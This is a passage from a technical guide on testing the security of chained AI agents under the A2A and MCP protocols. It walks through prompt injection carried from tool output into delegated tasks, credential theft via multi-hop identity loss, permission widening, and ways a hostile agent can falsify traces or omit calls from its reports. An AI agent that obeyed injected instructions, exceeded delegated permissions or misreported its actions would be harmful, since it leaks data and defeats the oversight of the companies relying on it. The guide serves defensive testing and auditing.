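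Unit 42 also proposes checking that a conversation stays on its original task. The client would record the purpose of the user's request, compare each new message with it, and end the session if the remote agent strayed too far. This check might catch an instruction to buy shares during a request for news, even though both concern the stock market. Clarifying questions are harder to judge, because a research agent may have a good reason to ask about the user's portfolio. The attacks in *ConVerse* are also hard to detect this way because they fit the subject of the conversation.

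Unit 42 reports no test of this check, but A can test it with the stand-in by mixing questions the task needs with hostile ones on the same subject, then counting how many hostile questions get through and how many legitimate ones end the session. A check that catches only off-topic messages would miss the kind of question that exposed the financial assistant's data.

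## What goes wrong when agents and protocols are chained?

Unlike the attackers described so far, an attacker in a longer chain doesn't have to write directly to the agent it wants to manipulate. Company A's assistant may read text from vendor B that repeats something B's agent read at vendor C, or in a database behind C, and A2A doesn't require B to show where the text came from. In the opposite direction, C receives B's token and message, and learns about the employee at company A only if B passes that information on. A tester who checks each connection separately can therefore find no faults even when the chain gives someone data they shouldn't see.

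### How the employee disappears

Lotfi and colleagues call this multi-hop identity loss. To see how it works, suppose some of the suppliers' accounts sit in a commercial credit register to which company A subscribes. C's agent can read them only if somebody at A supplies a token for the register. Suppose also that an attacker controls B's agent. The request then travels like this:

1. The employee logs in to A's assistant, so A knows who she is and which suppliers she may look up.
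2. A's assistant opens a task with B, using company A's token. B normally sees only company A.
3. B's agent opens a separate task with C, using B's own token. C sees only vendor B.
4. C's agent finds that it needs a token for the register and moves its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
5. B's agent moves its own task with A to the same state. A2A has no field here for the agent that first asked, the person the chain is working for or the number of agents in between.
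6. A's assistant shows the request to the employee. It appears in A's own window, so it looks like A's request.
7. The employee gets a token from the register. The register doesn't learn which agent asked for it either, so it can't judge whether the request makes sense.

If the token travels back through B, the attacker can copy it. Until the token expired, B's agent could read the accounts of companies nobody had asked about. It could also collect credentials in the same way from every customer whose request ended in such a pause.

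The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that asked for it, which would keep it from B. But A can't follow this advice without knowing which agent asked. B could name C in its message and give an address, but A would have no evidence beyond B's claim that the address belongs to C. Lotfi and colleagues conclude that the protection can't be enforced in a chain.

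The damage depends on the kind of credential. The attack is most serious with a bearer token, because B could use a copy of it. If the employee instead approved the request on the register's own website, and the register sent a token straight to C, B would never hold the token and couldn't steal anything. She would still be approving something without knowing who wanted it.

The proposed remedy would require the authorisation request to carry a signed record of who started the chain and which agents it passed through. The credential would also work only at one named service and only for a client that holds a matching private key. B might still copy the credential, but couldn't use it without C's key.

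### Approvals that grow on the way

An approval can also cover more than the employee meant to allow. Lotfi and colleagues list this as authorisation scope amplification but don't work through an attack. The parts of the specification they cite describe the pause for authorisation, and the example suggests how the amplification could happen.

C's agent asks for access to three suppliers' accounts for the length of one task. B's agent must relay this request to A in its own message, and writes "Approval needed to retrieve supplier accounts". The employee, thinking of her three suppliers, agrees. If the register then issues a token for A's whole subscription, the agents below her in the chain can read thousands of accounts.

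A request can widen as it passes along the chain even if no agent lies. An agent in the middle might ask for slightly more than it needs to avoid interrupting the user again, and the next agent up might do the same. A hostile agent in the middle can also widen the request on purpose.

The approval can also expand over time, because B's task with A stays open after the pause and B might use the same token for messages that arrive an hour later. Ghumare's caution about credentials and later messages addresses this second problem. To address the first, the register should list the suppliers and the expiry date on its own screen, using the token it is about to issue rather than B's description.

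### Agents that wait for one another

Lotfi and colleagues also list a deadlock caused by circular delegation, again without giving the steps. Suppose C's agent can't tell which of two companies with similar names the employee means. It looks for a research agent that can find out and picks B's. B's server treats this as a request from a new customer and gives it a new task identifier. B's agent can't answer until it gets the data from C's agent, which won't send it until B's agent answers.

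Every task is now in a permitted state, and A's assistant receives only the status `WORKING`. The agents have no shared identifier to link the second request to the same job as the first, and A2A has no time limit that would end the wait.

In a more expensive version, the agents loop indefinitely. If B's agent handles the second request by opening another task with C, and C's agent asks B again, each round adds two tasks and the cost of the model calls.

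Internet routers handle a similar problem with a counter in each packet. Every router lowers the counter by one, and the router that lowers it to zero discards the packet. Agents could pass on such a counter, but the protection would fail if a single agent dropped it. B can protect itself without other agents' help by capping the time and money it spends on each task and the number of open tasks per client.

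To test for circular delegation, the tester first sets a spending limit in case nothing stops the loop. The tester then stands in for C, sends every request straight back to B's agent as a new task, and counts how many tasks B's agent opens before something stops it.

### Which permissions may an agent pass on?

An agent in a chain should pass on only permissions it holds, a rule that Zheng and Zhang call delegation monotonicity. If H(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* holds, and D(*a*, *b*) is the set it passes to agent *b*, the rule is

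D(*a*, *b*) ⊆ H(*a*)

Here, unlike in Zheng and Zhang's own formula, H(*a*) includes permissions that *a* has received from others.

Take three permissions in company A's finance system: to list suppliers, to read invoices and to change bank details. A's assistant has all three.

| Step | Permissions passed on | Does the delegator hold them? |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | list suppliers, read invoices | Yes |
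| B to C | read invoices, change bank details | No, because B can't change bank details |

B breaks the rule by passing on the last permission, which it never had. This is possible because a permission often amounts to a claim that another system accepts. If C claims to be working for A, and A's finance system accepts the claim, C can change the bank details.

If the finance system compared C's permissions with A's to prevent this, the check would pass because A holds all three permissions. Only comparing C's permissions with B's reveals the violation, so each step needs its own check. Zheng and Zhang note that A2A has no mechanism to detect the breach.

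An agent that follows the rule and uses only permissions it holds can still disclose data improperly. Suppose company A has paid for access to the accounts of three companies, while B has its own contract with C that covers ten thousand. When A's employee asks about a fourth company, B's agent queries C under B's contract and returns that company's accounts. B had permission to make the query, but neither A nor its employee has any right to the data.

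Security engineers call a program in B's position a confused deputy, meaning that it has legitimate authority and someone else gets it to use that authority on their behalf. The remedy is to allow a task only what everyone above it in the chain may do:

allowed at C = H(employee) ∩ H(A) ∩ H(B)

In the example, the fourth company is missing from the first two sets, so C would refuse. But to apply this formula, C must know who the employee is and what she may see, and that information was lost two steps earlier.

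Bots inside a single organisation can have the same problem. In 2026, the security company Pillar Security reported that a low-privilege bot had triggered a privileged one in the repository of Google's Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. Both bots worked on the same repository, so the case crossed a boundary between privilege levels, not between vendors.

### From a tool's output to a delegated task

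Chains often join different protocols as well as different companies. B's research agent reads its market database over MCP and sends requests to C over A2A. Software that carries information from one protocol to another is called a bridge, and here B's agent is the bridge. Suppose an attacker has added an instruction to a company profile in the market database, for any agent that reads it to request another company's accounts and include them in the report.

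1. B's agent looks up a supplier over MCP, and the database returns the profile with the added sentence. The tool call is valid.
2. B's software places the profile in the model's input, next to the task from A.
3. The model follows the sentence and writes a new request for C.
4. B's software sends this request over A2A with B's token. The message is valid too.
5. C's agent receives a well-formed request from a customer it knows and sends the accounts.

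The attacker has no account with C and never contacted it. The fault lies in what B's agent did between the MCP and A2A connections, so testing each connection separately would miss it. The database returned a record correctly over MCP, and the server answered an authorised customer over A2A.

Zheng and Zhang use the term composition safety for the requirement that each protocol's security properties still hold when a bridge joins the protocols. Researchers who study cryptographic protocols have long known that these properties can fail when protocols are combined. Zheng and Zhang built five formal models of agent protocols, each joining two protocols or two systems that use the same protocol.

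| What the model joins | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A tool protocol and a delegation protocol | An instruction in a tool's output leads to a wider delegation |
| Two tool servers, one of which calls the other | Injected text and credentials pass through the first server, and the client has to rely on a second server it can't check |
| A tool protocol and a capability protocol | A sensitive request avoids a consent check by taking the route that has none |
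| A delegation protocol and a capability protocol | The protocols conflict over who has authority and when credentials end |
| Two organisations' delegation systems | Permissions grow at the border, because neither side verifies the other |

The researchers wrote 21 properties for these models. One requires that if a flaw in the first protocol compromises the bridge, no agent in the second protocol gains permissions it wasn't given. Another requires that every action the bridge takes appear in the audit records of at least one protocol. The model checker found a way to break 20 of them. The remaining property, which keeps the two domains separate in the last model, held because of how the researchers had built that model.

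The figure of 20 out of 21 sounds worse than it is, because the researchers chose the properties themselves and the protocols' designers never promised them. None of the protocols studied specifies how a bridge must behave, so the researchers also had to supply that behaviour. A product whose bridge checks permissions before it delegates might satisfy properties that failed in the model. Zheng and Zhang stress that analysing one protocol alone would reveal none of the 20 violations, but this is partly true by definition, since the properties concern the bridge and a single protocol doesn't have one.

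The models are also small, with two or three agents and two permissions, so they can't represent the three-permission example above. Their size matters more for the one success than for the failures, because a property that holds for two agents may fail for ten, whereas if two agents can break a property, a larger system that behaves like the model can break it too. The researchers rank chained tool servers as the most dangerous pattern because all five properties failed there, but the number of failed properties doesn't measure how likely or harmful an attack would be.

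The models also do not prove that anyone can exploit a particular product, and the preprint omits the full attack sequences. Lotfi and colleagues leave the combination of A2A and MCP to future work, including how prompt injection through MCP affects delegation over A2A.

### Protocol pivoting and the flaws behind it

Syed Anas Mohiuddin, a researcher who reports bugs in real MCP servers, describes much the same path in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) and calls it protocol pivoting. The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper submitted to the body that publishes many internet standards, and has no official approval.

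In Mohiuddin's account, an attacker gets an instruction into content that an agent reads. The agent then calls an MCP tool that reaches an internal service, and afterwards delegates a task over A2A to a second agent, which trusts the task because it trusts the sender. The second agent then negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity. The draft doesn't report an experiment in which an instruction completed this route, and leaves the subject for further analysis. Mohiuddin had also tested his scanner for MCP flaws only on servers built to contain them.

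By October, five organisations had fixed flaws that Stanciuc reported in their MCP servers, according to his article *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (2026). They were Google, the bank JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's digital directorate DINUM and the Indonesian city of Tangerang. All five flaws allowed server-side request forgery, because the servers didn't check where an address supplied by an agent would lead.

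The best documented flaw was in Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which gives agents access to databases and can also send web requests. *CVE-2026-14540 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, explains that the toolbox cleaned up the parameters users supplied but followed redirects without checking whether the new address was inside a private network. According to Stanciuc, Google's fix adds lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding, a trick in which a domain name points to a harmless address during the check and to a private one when the connection opens.

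The flaw affects versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and has a severity score of 8.0 out of 10, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026). The codes behind the score indicate that an attacker needs no account and no action by a user, and that nobody had reported an attack or published exploit code. They also list no effect on systems other than the toolbox, although reaching other systems is usually the purpose of such an attack. A company that runs the toolbox should therefore check what its own server can reach before relying on the score. MITRE's official record, *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), shows that Google assigned the vulnerability's identifier itself, so the company doesn't dispute that the flaw existed.

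A much milder flaw affected a tool from the security company Rapid7. A Russian news brief, *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP* (2026) ("AI agents can pass malicious commands to one another through MCP"), gives its severity as 2.7 and reports that Rapid7 fixed it in September. The brief doesn't explain how the flaw worked. The gap between 2.7 and 8.0 suggests that a company can learn little about its own risk from the label "protocol pivoting".

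Mohiuddin argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake. JPMorgan's case fits that prediction well. Its server for searching documentation had two tools that fetched content. One checked each address against a list of permitted domains, while the other fetched whatever address the caller supplied. JPMorgan had adapted the server from an Amazon project that never fetched callers' addresses, so its developers didn't inherit the mistake. Still, five cases don't show how common the flaw is unless we also know how many servers Mohiuddin examined and how many were sound. He also says that five servers run by US federal agencies still have open findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

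### Is it just prompt injection?

Markus Vervier of the security firm X41 D-Sec thinks protocol pivoting is essentially a form of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*. He has a strong case. The attack begins with an injected instruction, which is not a new technique, and the vendors fixed flaws of a type that web developers have known about for many years.

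The new name does describe the behaviour of the second agent, which carries out a request it would have refused from the attacker because the request comes from an agent it already serves. Better detection of injected text might stop the attack at the first agent, but a permission check at the second would stop it even if the first had been completely fooled. Even testers who accept Vervier's description therefore need to test the second agent separately.

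The vendors' fixes also confirm that the MCP step of a pivot can work in real software, but they don't confirm the A2A step that follows. Google's flaw was in how one server handled redirects, and an attacker could exploit it without a second agent. The fixes therefore don't support the Russian brief's broader claim that the cases demonstrate agents passing malicious instructions down a chain.

The five cases don't demonstrate an attack between companies. Each flaw was in a single organisation's server or software, though an outside company's agent could be the caller, and this seems quite likely for the server that DINUM runs for France's open-data platform. The attacks that do cross from one company to another, such as identity loss and the widening of permissions between two delegation systems, come from formal models.

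### Following a permission, a marker and a credential

Because the published evidence covers only single servers and models, a company that relies on a chain has to test that chain itself. The best arrangement is for the tester to control both ends, running a copy of A's assistant and a stand-in for C, while vendor B points a test version of its agent at the stand-in. The tester can then compare what enters B's agent with what comes out, without access to its internals. If B won't agree, the tester can replace B with a stand-in too, but the results will then apply only to A's assistant.

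To trace a permission from A to C, the tester creates two employees at A. One is allowed to see only the accounts of supplier S-104, and the other is allowed to see those of S-104 and S-221. Both employees ask the same question about the two suppliers, and the tester compares the requests that reach C.

| What the tester finds | What it means |
|---|---|
| A's assistant never asks about S-221 for the first employee | A applies her permissions before it delegates, so C doesn't have to |
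| A sends B the same request for both employees, without naming them | The identity disappears at A |
| A names the employee, but C's request doesn't | The identity disappears at B |
| C receives the right name with each request | The identity survives, but C may still ignore it or accept a false one |

In the last case, the tester needs the real C, or at least its permission software. From B's position, the tester sends C a request that names the second employee, although the first one asked. If C returns the accounts of S-221, it is relying on B's claim about who is asking. As a control, the tester should also ask for S-104 on behalf of each employee.

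A tester can use a marker string to check whether text from a tool turns into a delegated task. The tester adds a record to a test copy of B's database, and the record contains an instruction to request the accounts of S-999, a supplier that doesn't exist. If C's stand-in receives a request for S-999, the instruction may have crossed from MCP to A2A. But a research agent might look up any company it reads about, so the tester also runs a control in which the same record mentions S-999 only as an ordinary fact. The system fails the test only if requests for S-999 are clearly more frequent with the instruction than with the mention alone.

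The tester should use a different invented supplier for each place where text can enter the chain, so that the number identifies the source. It is also worth sending a marker the other way, from C's artifact through B to A's assistant, to check whether B's agent removes the instruction, repeats it or rewrites it as its own advice. A rewritten instruction would be the hardest for A to detect.

Testers should record results for each hop as well as for the whole chain. Suppose B's agent passes on the instruction in 30 of 100 runs, and C's agent acts on it in 15 of those 30. The chain fails in 15% of runs, but C's agent fails in 50% of the runs where the instruction reaches it. If A later replaced B's agent with a less careful one, the 50% figure would better indicate the danger.

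Following a credential takes more thought, because a tester can't see whether B has kept a copy. Waiting to find out whether B misuses it proves little, since an honest vendor won't and a dishonest one may wait longer. The tester can instead find out whether a kept copy would work:

1. The tester sets up a stand-in for the credit register that issues harmless tokens, a different one for each run.
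2. The chain runs until the request for authorisation reaches A, and the test employee approves it.
3. The tester notes which agents receive the token. If C's request reached the employee through B, only C should have it.
4. C's stand-in uses the token once, which should succeed.
5. The tester presents the same token from another machine that doesn't hold C's key, then asks for a supplier outside the approval, and finally tries again after the task has ended.

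Each attempt in the last step should fail. If the first succeeds, anyone who copies the token can use it. If the second succeeds, the approval covers more than was originally granted. If the third succeeds, access lasts longer than the work it was meant for. The tester uses C's machine and key for the last two attempts, because otherwise the register might reject them only for coming from the wrong machine or using the wrong key. The stand-in register must apply the same rules as the real one, or the results will apply only to the stand-in.

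A related fault can occur where B's agent uses MCP. The security company Bishop Fox describes token passthrough, in which an MCP server accepts a token without checking that it was issued for that server, then passes it to another service. That service receives the client's token even though the MCP server sent the request, so it may record the wrong party as the sender. To test for this, a tester presents the MCP server with a valid token issued for a different service. The server should refuse it at once. If the token reaches a stand-in service behind the server, the server has passed it through.

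## What can a tester see and log from outside?

A tester who runs stand-ins at both ends can watch what enters and leaves vendor B's agent. Company A doesn't have this setup in daily use, so when something goes wrong, it has to work from its own records and whatever B agrees to share.

How much anyone can learn about a request from A to B depends on where they look. The five vantage points are the employee's screen, the log of A's assistant, a gateway between the companies, B's log, and A's and B's logs combined.

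| Event | Employee's screen | A's log | Gateway | B's log | Joined logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's assistant delegates to B | Only if the assistant displays it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from both ends |
| B's agent asks a follow-up question | Only if the assistant passes it on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, from both ends |
| B's agent calls a tool | No | Only if B reports it | No | Yes | Yes, on B's word |
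| B's agent delegates to C | Only if C needs an approval | Only if B reports it | Only if B's outgoing traffic also uses it | Yes | Yes, on B's word |
| B returns an artifact | Usually a summary by A's assistant | Yes, as received | Yes, in transit | Yes, as sent | Both versions, which A can compare |

The employee's screen usually shows the least. Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026), in *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, argue that an approval screen can show one agent's general intent but hide that a second agent calls a payment service and a third changes a financial database. They drew up their list of threats with a language model and had an expert review it, so it doesn't show how often this happens. A tester should still save a copy of the screen, because it is the only evidence of what the employee knew when approving an action.

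A's log is the best record that A controls. In Unit 42's demonstrations, the client's log contained every smuggled question. A has to log events as they happen, because B may not be able to supply the details later. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, a client that looks up a task gets its current state but no list of earlier states. The server may return fewer messages than the client asks for, and it leaves artifacts out of task lists unless the client requests them.

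A gateway keeps a record that A's assistant can't alter, which helps if an attacker has taken over the assistant. Google's *Enterprise-Ready Features for A2A Agents*, a guide that predates version 1.0, strongly recommends this kind of gateway for agents that outsiders can reach. But the gateway must decrypt messages to read them, so it handles every credential they carry. It can also miss traffic, because B's webhook notifications may enter A's network by another route, and A's software may fetch a file directly from an address in an artifact. A tester should trace both routes before relying on the gateway's log.

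### What should each record contain?

A useful log has one record for each message, state change and tool call. With the fields below, a tester can reconstruct most of what happened on A's side.

| Field | What A records | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Time | When A sent or received the message, and separately any time that B states | The two companies' clocks may differ |
| Principal | The employee, and the identity that A presented to B | B may have seen only company A |
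| `contextId` and `taskId` | Both, together with the `messageId` | The first message has no `taskId`, because B hasn't created the task yet |
| Trace identifier | The identifier that A sent with the request | B may have replaced it |
| Card version and hash | The version B states and a hash of the whole card | B can change the card without changing the version |
| Message hash | A hash of the content | Both companies must compute it in the same way |
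| State change | The old state, the new state and who reported it | `COMPLETED` is B's claim |
| Tool action | The tool, its inputs, and whether the call ran or a rule blocked it | For B's tools, A has only B's account |
| Credential scope | What the credential allows, where and until when | The log must never contain the credential itself |
| Basis | Whether A observed the event or B reported it | Without this field, a claim by B can later pass for an observation |

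A2A messages have no dedicated field for the principal, so a log that stores only message bodies can't show who sent them. The logging software has to take the identity from A's login system and from the credential sent with the request.

A hash is a short value computed from data, and any change to the data almost certainly changes the hash. JSON allows a card's fields to arrive in a different order, which would change the hash but not the card's meaning. According to Ghumare, A2A avoids this problem when signing cards by putting the fields and spacing into a fixed form. A can do the same before hashing. It should also keep a copy of each card, since a hash can show that something changed but not what.

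Message hashes let A and B check whether they recorded the same message without showing each other the text. But someone who has the hash of a short message may be able to guess the text. If the message contains only a supplier number, they could try every number until one matched. The companies can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash computation. They also have to agree on the format in which they hash the message, because a gateway that converts JSON into Protocol Buffers changes the bytes without changing the content.

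A still needs the text to investigate an incident. It can store the text separately from the hashes, delete it sooner and let fewer people read it.

### An incident in seven rows

Suppose a salesperson at supplier S-221 mentions the confidential end date of A's contract with a competitor, S-104. A searches its logs and finds that the assistant sent the date to B a week earlier.

| Time | A's records | What they establish |
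|---|---|---|
| 09:14:02 | The assistant asks B about the debts of three suppliers. The principal is employee E-17, but B sees only company A. The card's hash is the one A approved | B hadn't changed its card |
| 09:14:03 | B creates task T-88, which soon moves to `WORKING` | B accepted the request |
| 09:16:40 | T-88 moves to `INPUT_REQUIRED`. B's agent asks when A's contracts with the suppliers end | The question went beyond the original request |
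| 09:16:44 | The assistant calls `read_contracts` with a credential for all supplier contracts | The assistant could read far more than the task needed |
| 09:16:47 | The assistant sends B three dates. The log contains no approval | The dates left company A |
| 09:16:47 to 09:21:15 | **No records. A's evidence about the dates stops here** | Nothing about what B did with them |
| 09:21:15 | B returns the report and sets T-88 to `COMPLETED` | B delivered an artifact |

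The records prove that A disclosed the dates to B, but not that S-221 learned the date from B, because an employee of A or of S-104 could have revealed it. The records also don't show why B's agent asked the question. B's developers may have written it into the agent's instructions, or the agent may have picked it up from a poisoned record in its market database.

B's log could show what happened during the gap of four and a half minutes. If it contained a request to C at 09:17:05 that included the dates, A would know to question C next. If it contained no such request, A would be less certain, because B wrote the log and might have left the request out. C's log could then confirm or contradict B's. A doesn't need either log to fix its own fault, which was to let the assistant read every supplier contract while answering an outside agent.

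### Carrying one identifier through three companies

To join their logs, the companies need an identifier that stays the same from A to C, which A2A's task identifiers don't. The usual solution is a format from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), a body that develops web standards. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines an HTTP header called `traceparent`:

```
traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01
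```

The header contains the format's version, a 32-digit trace-id for the whole request, a 16-digit parent-id for the operation that sent it, and two digits of flags. It passes along the chain like this:

1. A's software makes up a random trace-id and sends it to B with the identifier of A's own operation.
2. B's software records both. When it calls C, it keeps the trace-id but replaces the parent-id with the identifier of B's operation.
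3. C's software records the trace-id and B's operation.

Anyone who has all three logs can find the records with that trace-id and use the parent-ids to work out which operation led to which. But the header carries only identifiers, and each company keeps its own records, so even with an unbroken trace, A learns nothing about C until B or C shares its log.

The trace also doesn't identify the employee. W3C forbids tracing software from putting personal information in `traceparent` or its companion header `tracestate`, which holds data specific to particular tracing products. A separate W3C format, Baggage, carries application-defined properties. A could use it to send a reference to the employee, but each agent in the chain could read or change the reference before passing it on.

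The companies also have to label their records in the same way. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting monitoring data, publishes shared names. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span (the record of one operation within a trace) called `invoke_agent` for a call to an agent. This span has fields for the agent's name, identifier and version, and one for the conversation, which suits A2A's `contextId`. A task's identifier and state have no equally obvious field, so two companies may record them under different names.

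These records include the text of messages only if someone switches that option on. This default protects private data, but A might discover after an incident that the log has no message text to examine. OpenTelemetry also cautions that the field for the model's provider is based on the information available to the recording software and may be wrong, for instance if one provider's interface passes requests to another provider's model.

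### What A2A adds to tracing

Google says that A2A clients and servers SHOULD take part in distributed tracing and SHOULD pass on the W3C headers. A later version of this advice, in *Enterprise Implementation of A2A*, writes "should" in lower case. Many specifications, including W3C's, give the word its formal meaning only in capitals, so the later version reads as ordinary advice. B could ignore either version without breaking a mandatory rule of A2A.

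Optional extensions can provide more information. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025) describes one that adds a `ResponseTrace` to B's response to the client, listing the tools and agents that B's agent called. If C also supports the extension, B can nest C's list inside its own. In the incident above, this extension might have shown A a call to C between 09:16 and 09:21.

The traceability extension from aion works the other way. It sends the W3C headers with each A2A request, but servers are advised not to return trace information in their responses. Participants are supposed to compare records in a shared logging system instead. This works well inside one company, but A, B and C probably don't have such a system. A tester who reads only that an agent "supports traceability" therefore can't tell whether A will receive a list of B's actions or nothing.

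### How far along are the standards?

Trace Context Level 1, which defines the header shown above, is the only finished standard among these. It became a W3C Recommendation in February 2020, and its current text dates from November 2021. Level 2 improves how software generates random identifiers. W3C's *Distributed Tracing Working Group Charter* (2025) listed it as a Candidate Recommendation, the stage before a final standard, with completion expected by the end of 2025. A W3C mailing-list notice (2026) marks a change about random identifiers for inclusion in Level 2, which suggests that work continued into April 2026. *Trace Context Level 3* is only an editor's draft. Baggage was also a Candidate Recommendation in August 2025, with completion planned for the second quarter of 2026.

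OpenTelemetry's conventions for agents are less settled, and their official status is "Development". OpenTelemetry's *Moved* directs readers to the conventions' new repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June and reports that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. OpenTelemetry also has conventions for MCP, which B could use to record its database calls. Names may still change, so A and B should agree on a version and write it into each record.

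### How traces break

According to W3C, traces commonly break because a system along the way loses the `traceparent` header or starts a new trace. Losing the header is a fault, because *Trace Context* requires tracing software to pass on any `traceparent` it receives. A company may start a new trace at its border so that outsiders can't tell which requests belong together, although W3C asks companies to do this rarely.

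Recording every request takes a lot of storage and processing, so many systems record only a sample, which can leave gaps in the logs even when the header arrives. The last digit of the example header indicates that A may have recorded this request and that B is encouraged, but not required, to do the same.

An A2A task can involve many separate web requests, such as the original message, an answer to a question an hour later, and a webhook notification that B sends to A. Unless the developers link these requests, they may end up in several traces. Ghumare advises labelling spans with the `taskId` and `contextId`, which would let A gather the spans that belong to one task. Tracing may also stop where B's agent uses MCP. A tool that runs on the same machine can exchange messages through the program's standard input and output, which has no HTTP headers, so B's developers have to pass the trace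 identifier another way.

A tester can find out what B does by standing in for C and giving A's request a known trace-id.

| What arrives at C's stand-in | What B's software probably did |
|---|---|
| The same trace-id with a new parent-id | It continued the trace |
| The same trace-id and the same parent-id | It forwarded the header without recording an operation of its own |
| A different trace-id | It started a new trace |
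| No header | It lost or removed the header |

None of these results violates A2A's mandatory rules. The tester should repeat the test with a task that pauses for a question, because B's software may continue the trace for the first message but lose it after the pause.

### Why a hostile agent can falsify a trace

Nothing in `traceparent` proves who wrote it. An attacker who controls B's agent can make it start a new trace before contacting an outside server, so that the request doesn't appear under A's trace-id. The agent can also omit the request from its `ResponseTrace`, or list a harmless database search that never took place, and every field would still have the right format.

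False trace information can also harm the company that receives it. W3C warns that an attacker can reuse trace-ids so that unrelated requests appear to belong together, which makes the monitoring data useless. An attacker can also mark every request for recording, to slow down the service or run up its monitoring bill. A public service should therefore limit how much it records for each caller, and B should do the same for A's requests.

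A can detect a false list of calls from B only by comparing it with someone else's record. If C's log contains a request from B that B's list omits, either the log or the list is wrong. To check B's reporting in advance, the tester gives B a task that needs data from C and compares B's list with the requests that reach the stand-in for C. A match shows that B's software reported those calls accurately in that run, but B may also have called servers the tester doesn't control.

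### No protocol requires a complete record

A can't rely on the protocols to require B to keep a log. Zheng and Zhang found that none of the protocols they compared mandates a comprehensive audit trail. MCP recommends logging, the white-paper protocol doesn't mention it, and neither A2A nor ACP requires it. Google's guide advises companies to keep audit records of new tasks, important state changes and sensitive actions, but this is only guidance, so an A2A vendor that keeps no such records could still follow the specification.

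The researchers' own principle is that every operation must produce a matching audit record. For their formal models, they reduce it to a count:

audit_count ≥ msg_count

A tester should pair each message with its own audit record, using the `messageId` and the message hash, and report any that remain unpaired. A program can easily check that there are never fewer records than messages, but this check can miss unlogged messages. If B's agent handles three messages and writes three records about the first one, the counts match even though two messages have no record.

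Even complete logs for both protocols might not show B's agent turning an instruction from its market database into a request to C. Zheng and Zhang point out that software joining two protocols falls outside the audit rules of both. B's developers would have to record which database result was in the model's input when it wrote the request. That record would show that the instruction could have influenced the request, though not that it did.

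### Logs that reveal later changes

B might also edit its log after A complains. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable by linking each record to the one before it. If *r*ₙ is record number *n*, H is a hash function and ‖ means joining two pieces of data, then

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *r*ₙ)

Changing record 3 changes *h*₃, and therefore every value after it. But B keeps the log and could recompute all these values. To prevent this, B has to give the latest value to someone else, for example by sending it to A whenever a task ends. If B later rewrites an earlier record, the log will no longer produce the value that A holds. A needs only this one short value, and B doesn't have to reveal any records until there is a dispute.

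In the incident, B would have sent A the latest value at 09:21:15. When A asked about the contract dates a week later, B could no longer have removed a record from that morning without A noticing. This is useful because a dishonest vendor would have to falsify its log before it knew what anyone would ask.

The method can't show that a record was true when B wrote it. If B's agent sent the dates to an outside server but logged only a database search, the log would pass every check, because an event that was never recorded leaves no gap in the chain. B could also keep one log for A and another for C, each internally consistent, and the two customers would find out only if they compared values. B can still change any records it has written since it last sent out a value.

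These logs also conflict with the duty to delete personal data, because removing a record breaks the chain. B can avoid this by chaining only keyed hashes and storing the text elsewhere, so that it can delete the text and its key without breaking the chain.

### Can A detect an attack from the traffic alone?

A gateway could also look for attacks while the agents are talking. It might raise an alert when B's agent asks more questions than usual, when a reply contains data the original request didn't mention, or when an artifact points to an unfamiliar address. In the incident, the request for contract dates might have triggered the second rule.

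None of the published tests described earlier measured how well this works on messages between agents.

Monitoring the connection between A and B can't reveal some attacks, however good the detector is. If B's agent passes A's data to an outsider, the transfer never crosses that connection. If company D plants a false claim in A's conversation, the hostile message travels over D's connection instead.

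False alarms are a problem even when attacks are visible in the traffic. Suppose 10,000 tasks pass through the gateway each day and ten of them are hostile. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the honest tasks would produce about 109 alerts a day, of which only nine, or about one in twelve, would be real. A might accept this if an alert only delayed a reply until someone had looked at it, but not if every alert cancelled the task.

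A tester can measure detection by having the hostile stand-in for B run the same tasks honestly and with an attack, then giving the detector the unlabeled messages. The tester then repeats the test with A's tool log added to the detector's input. If detection improves a lot, A should connect the detector to its assistant as well as to the gateway. In the incident, for example, the messages contain three dates, but only the tool log shows that the assistant had to open its contract database to get them.

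### How much should B disclose?

Most of these gaps would shrink if B told A more, but B has commercial reasons to refuse. Its instructions, its choice of tools and the order in which it uses them may be what A is paying for, and a competitor could become a customer to copy them. B also has reason to withhold C's name, because A might buy the accounts directly from C.

Privacy is another reason to limit disclosure. B's logs contain other customers' questions, and its agent may have used their data in the same run. A also has a reason to want limits, because if B shared full logs with everyone in a chain, C would learn what A's employee asked. W3C notes that even trace headers can let a company link separate requests and guess who made them, or reveal which monitoring software the sender uses. Google advises agents to exchange only the sensitive data they need, and argues that opacity fits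 the usual separation of client and server in web services.

But A is responsible for its own data, and can't investigate a leak if it doesn't know who received the data. Its employee also can't meaningfully approve a request from an agent she has never heard of. The vendors have strong reasons to keep B's instructions and its model's reasoning private, but much weaker reasons to hide the fact that A's data went to another company. A can learn that without seeing how B's agent reached its answer.

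For each task, B could therefore give A a short list of every outside organisation that received A's data, the kind of data, and which permissions B used and when. B would keep the full records for an agreed period, send A the latest value from its tamper-evident log, and disclose the text of the records only after an incident, perhaps to an auditor whom both companies trust. Naming C would still be contentious. B could give the name to the auditor and send A a code that always stands for the same company, so that A could at least see when a new recipient appeared. But a code wouldn't be enough when C asks for a credential or an approval.

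## What can be verified about a remote agent?

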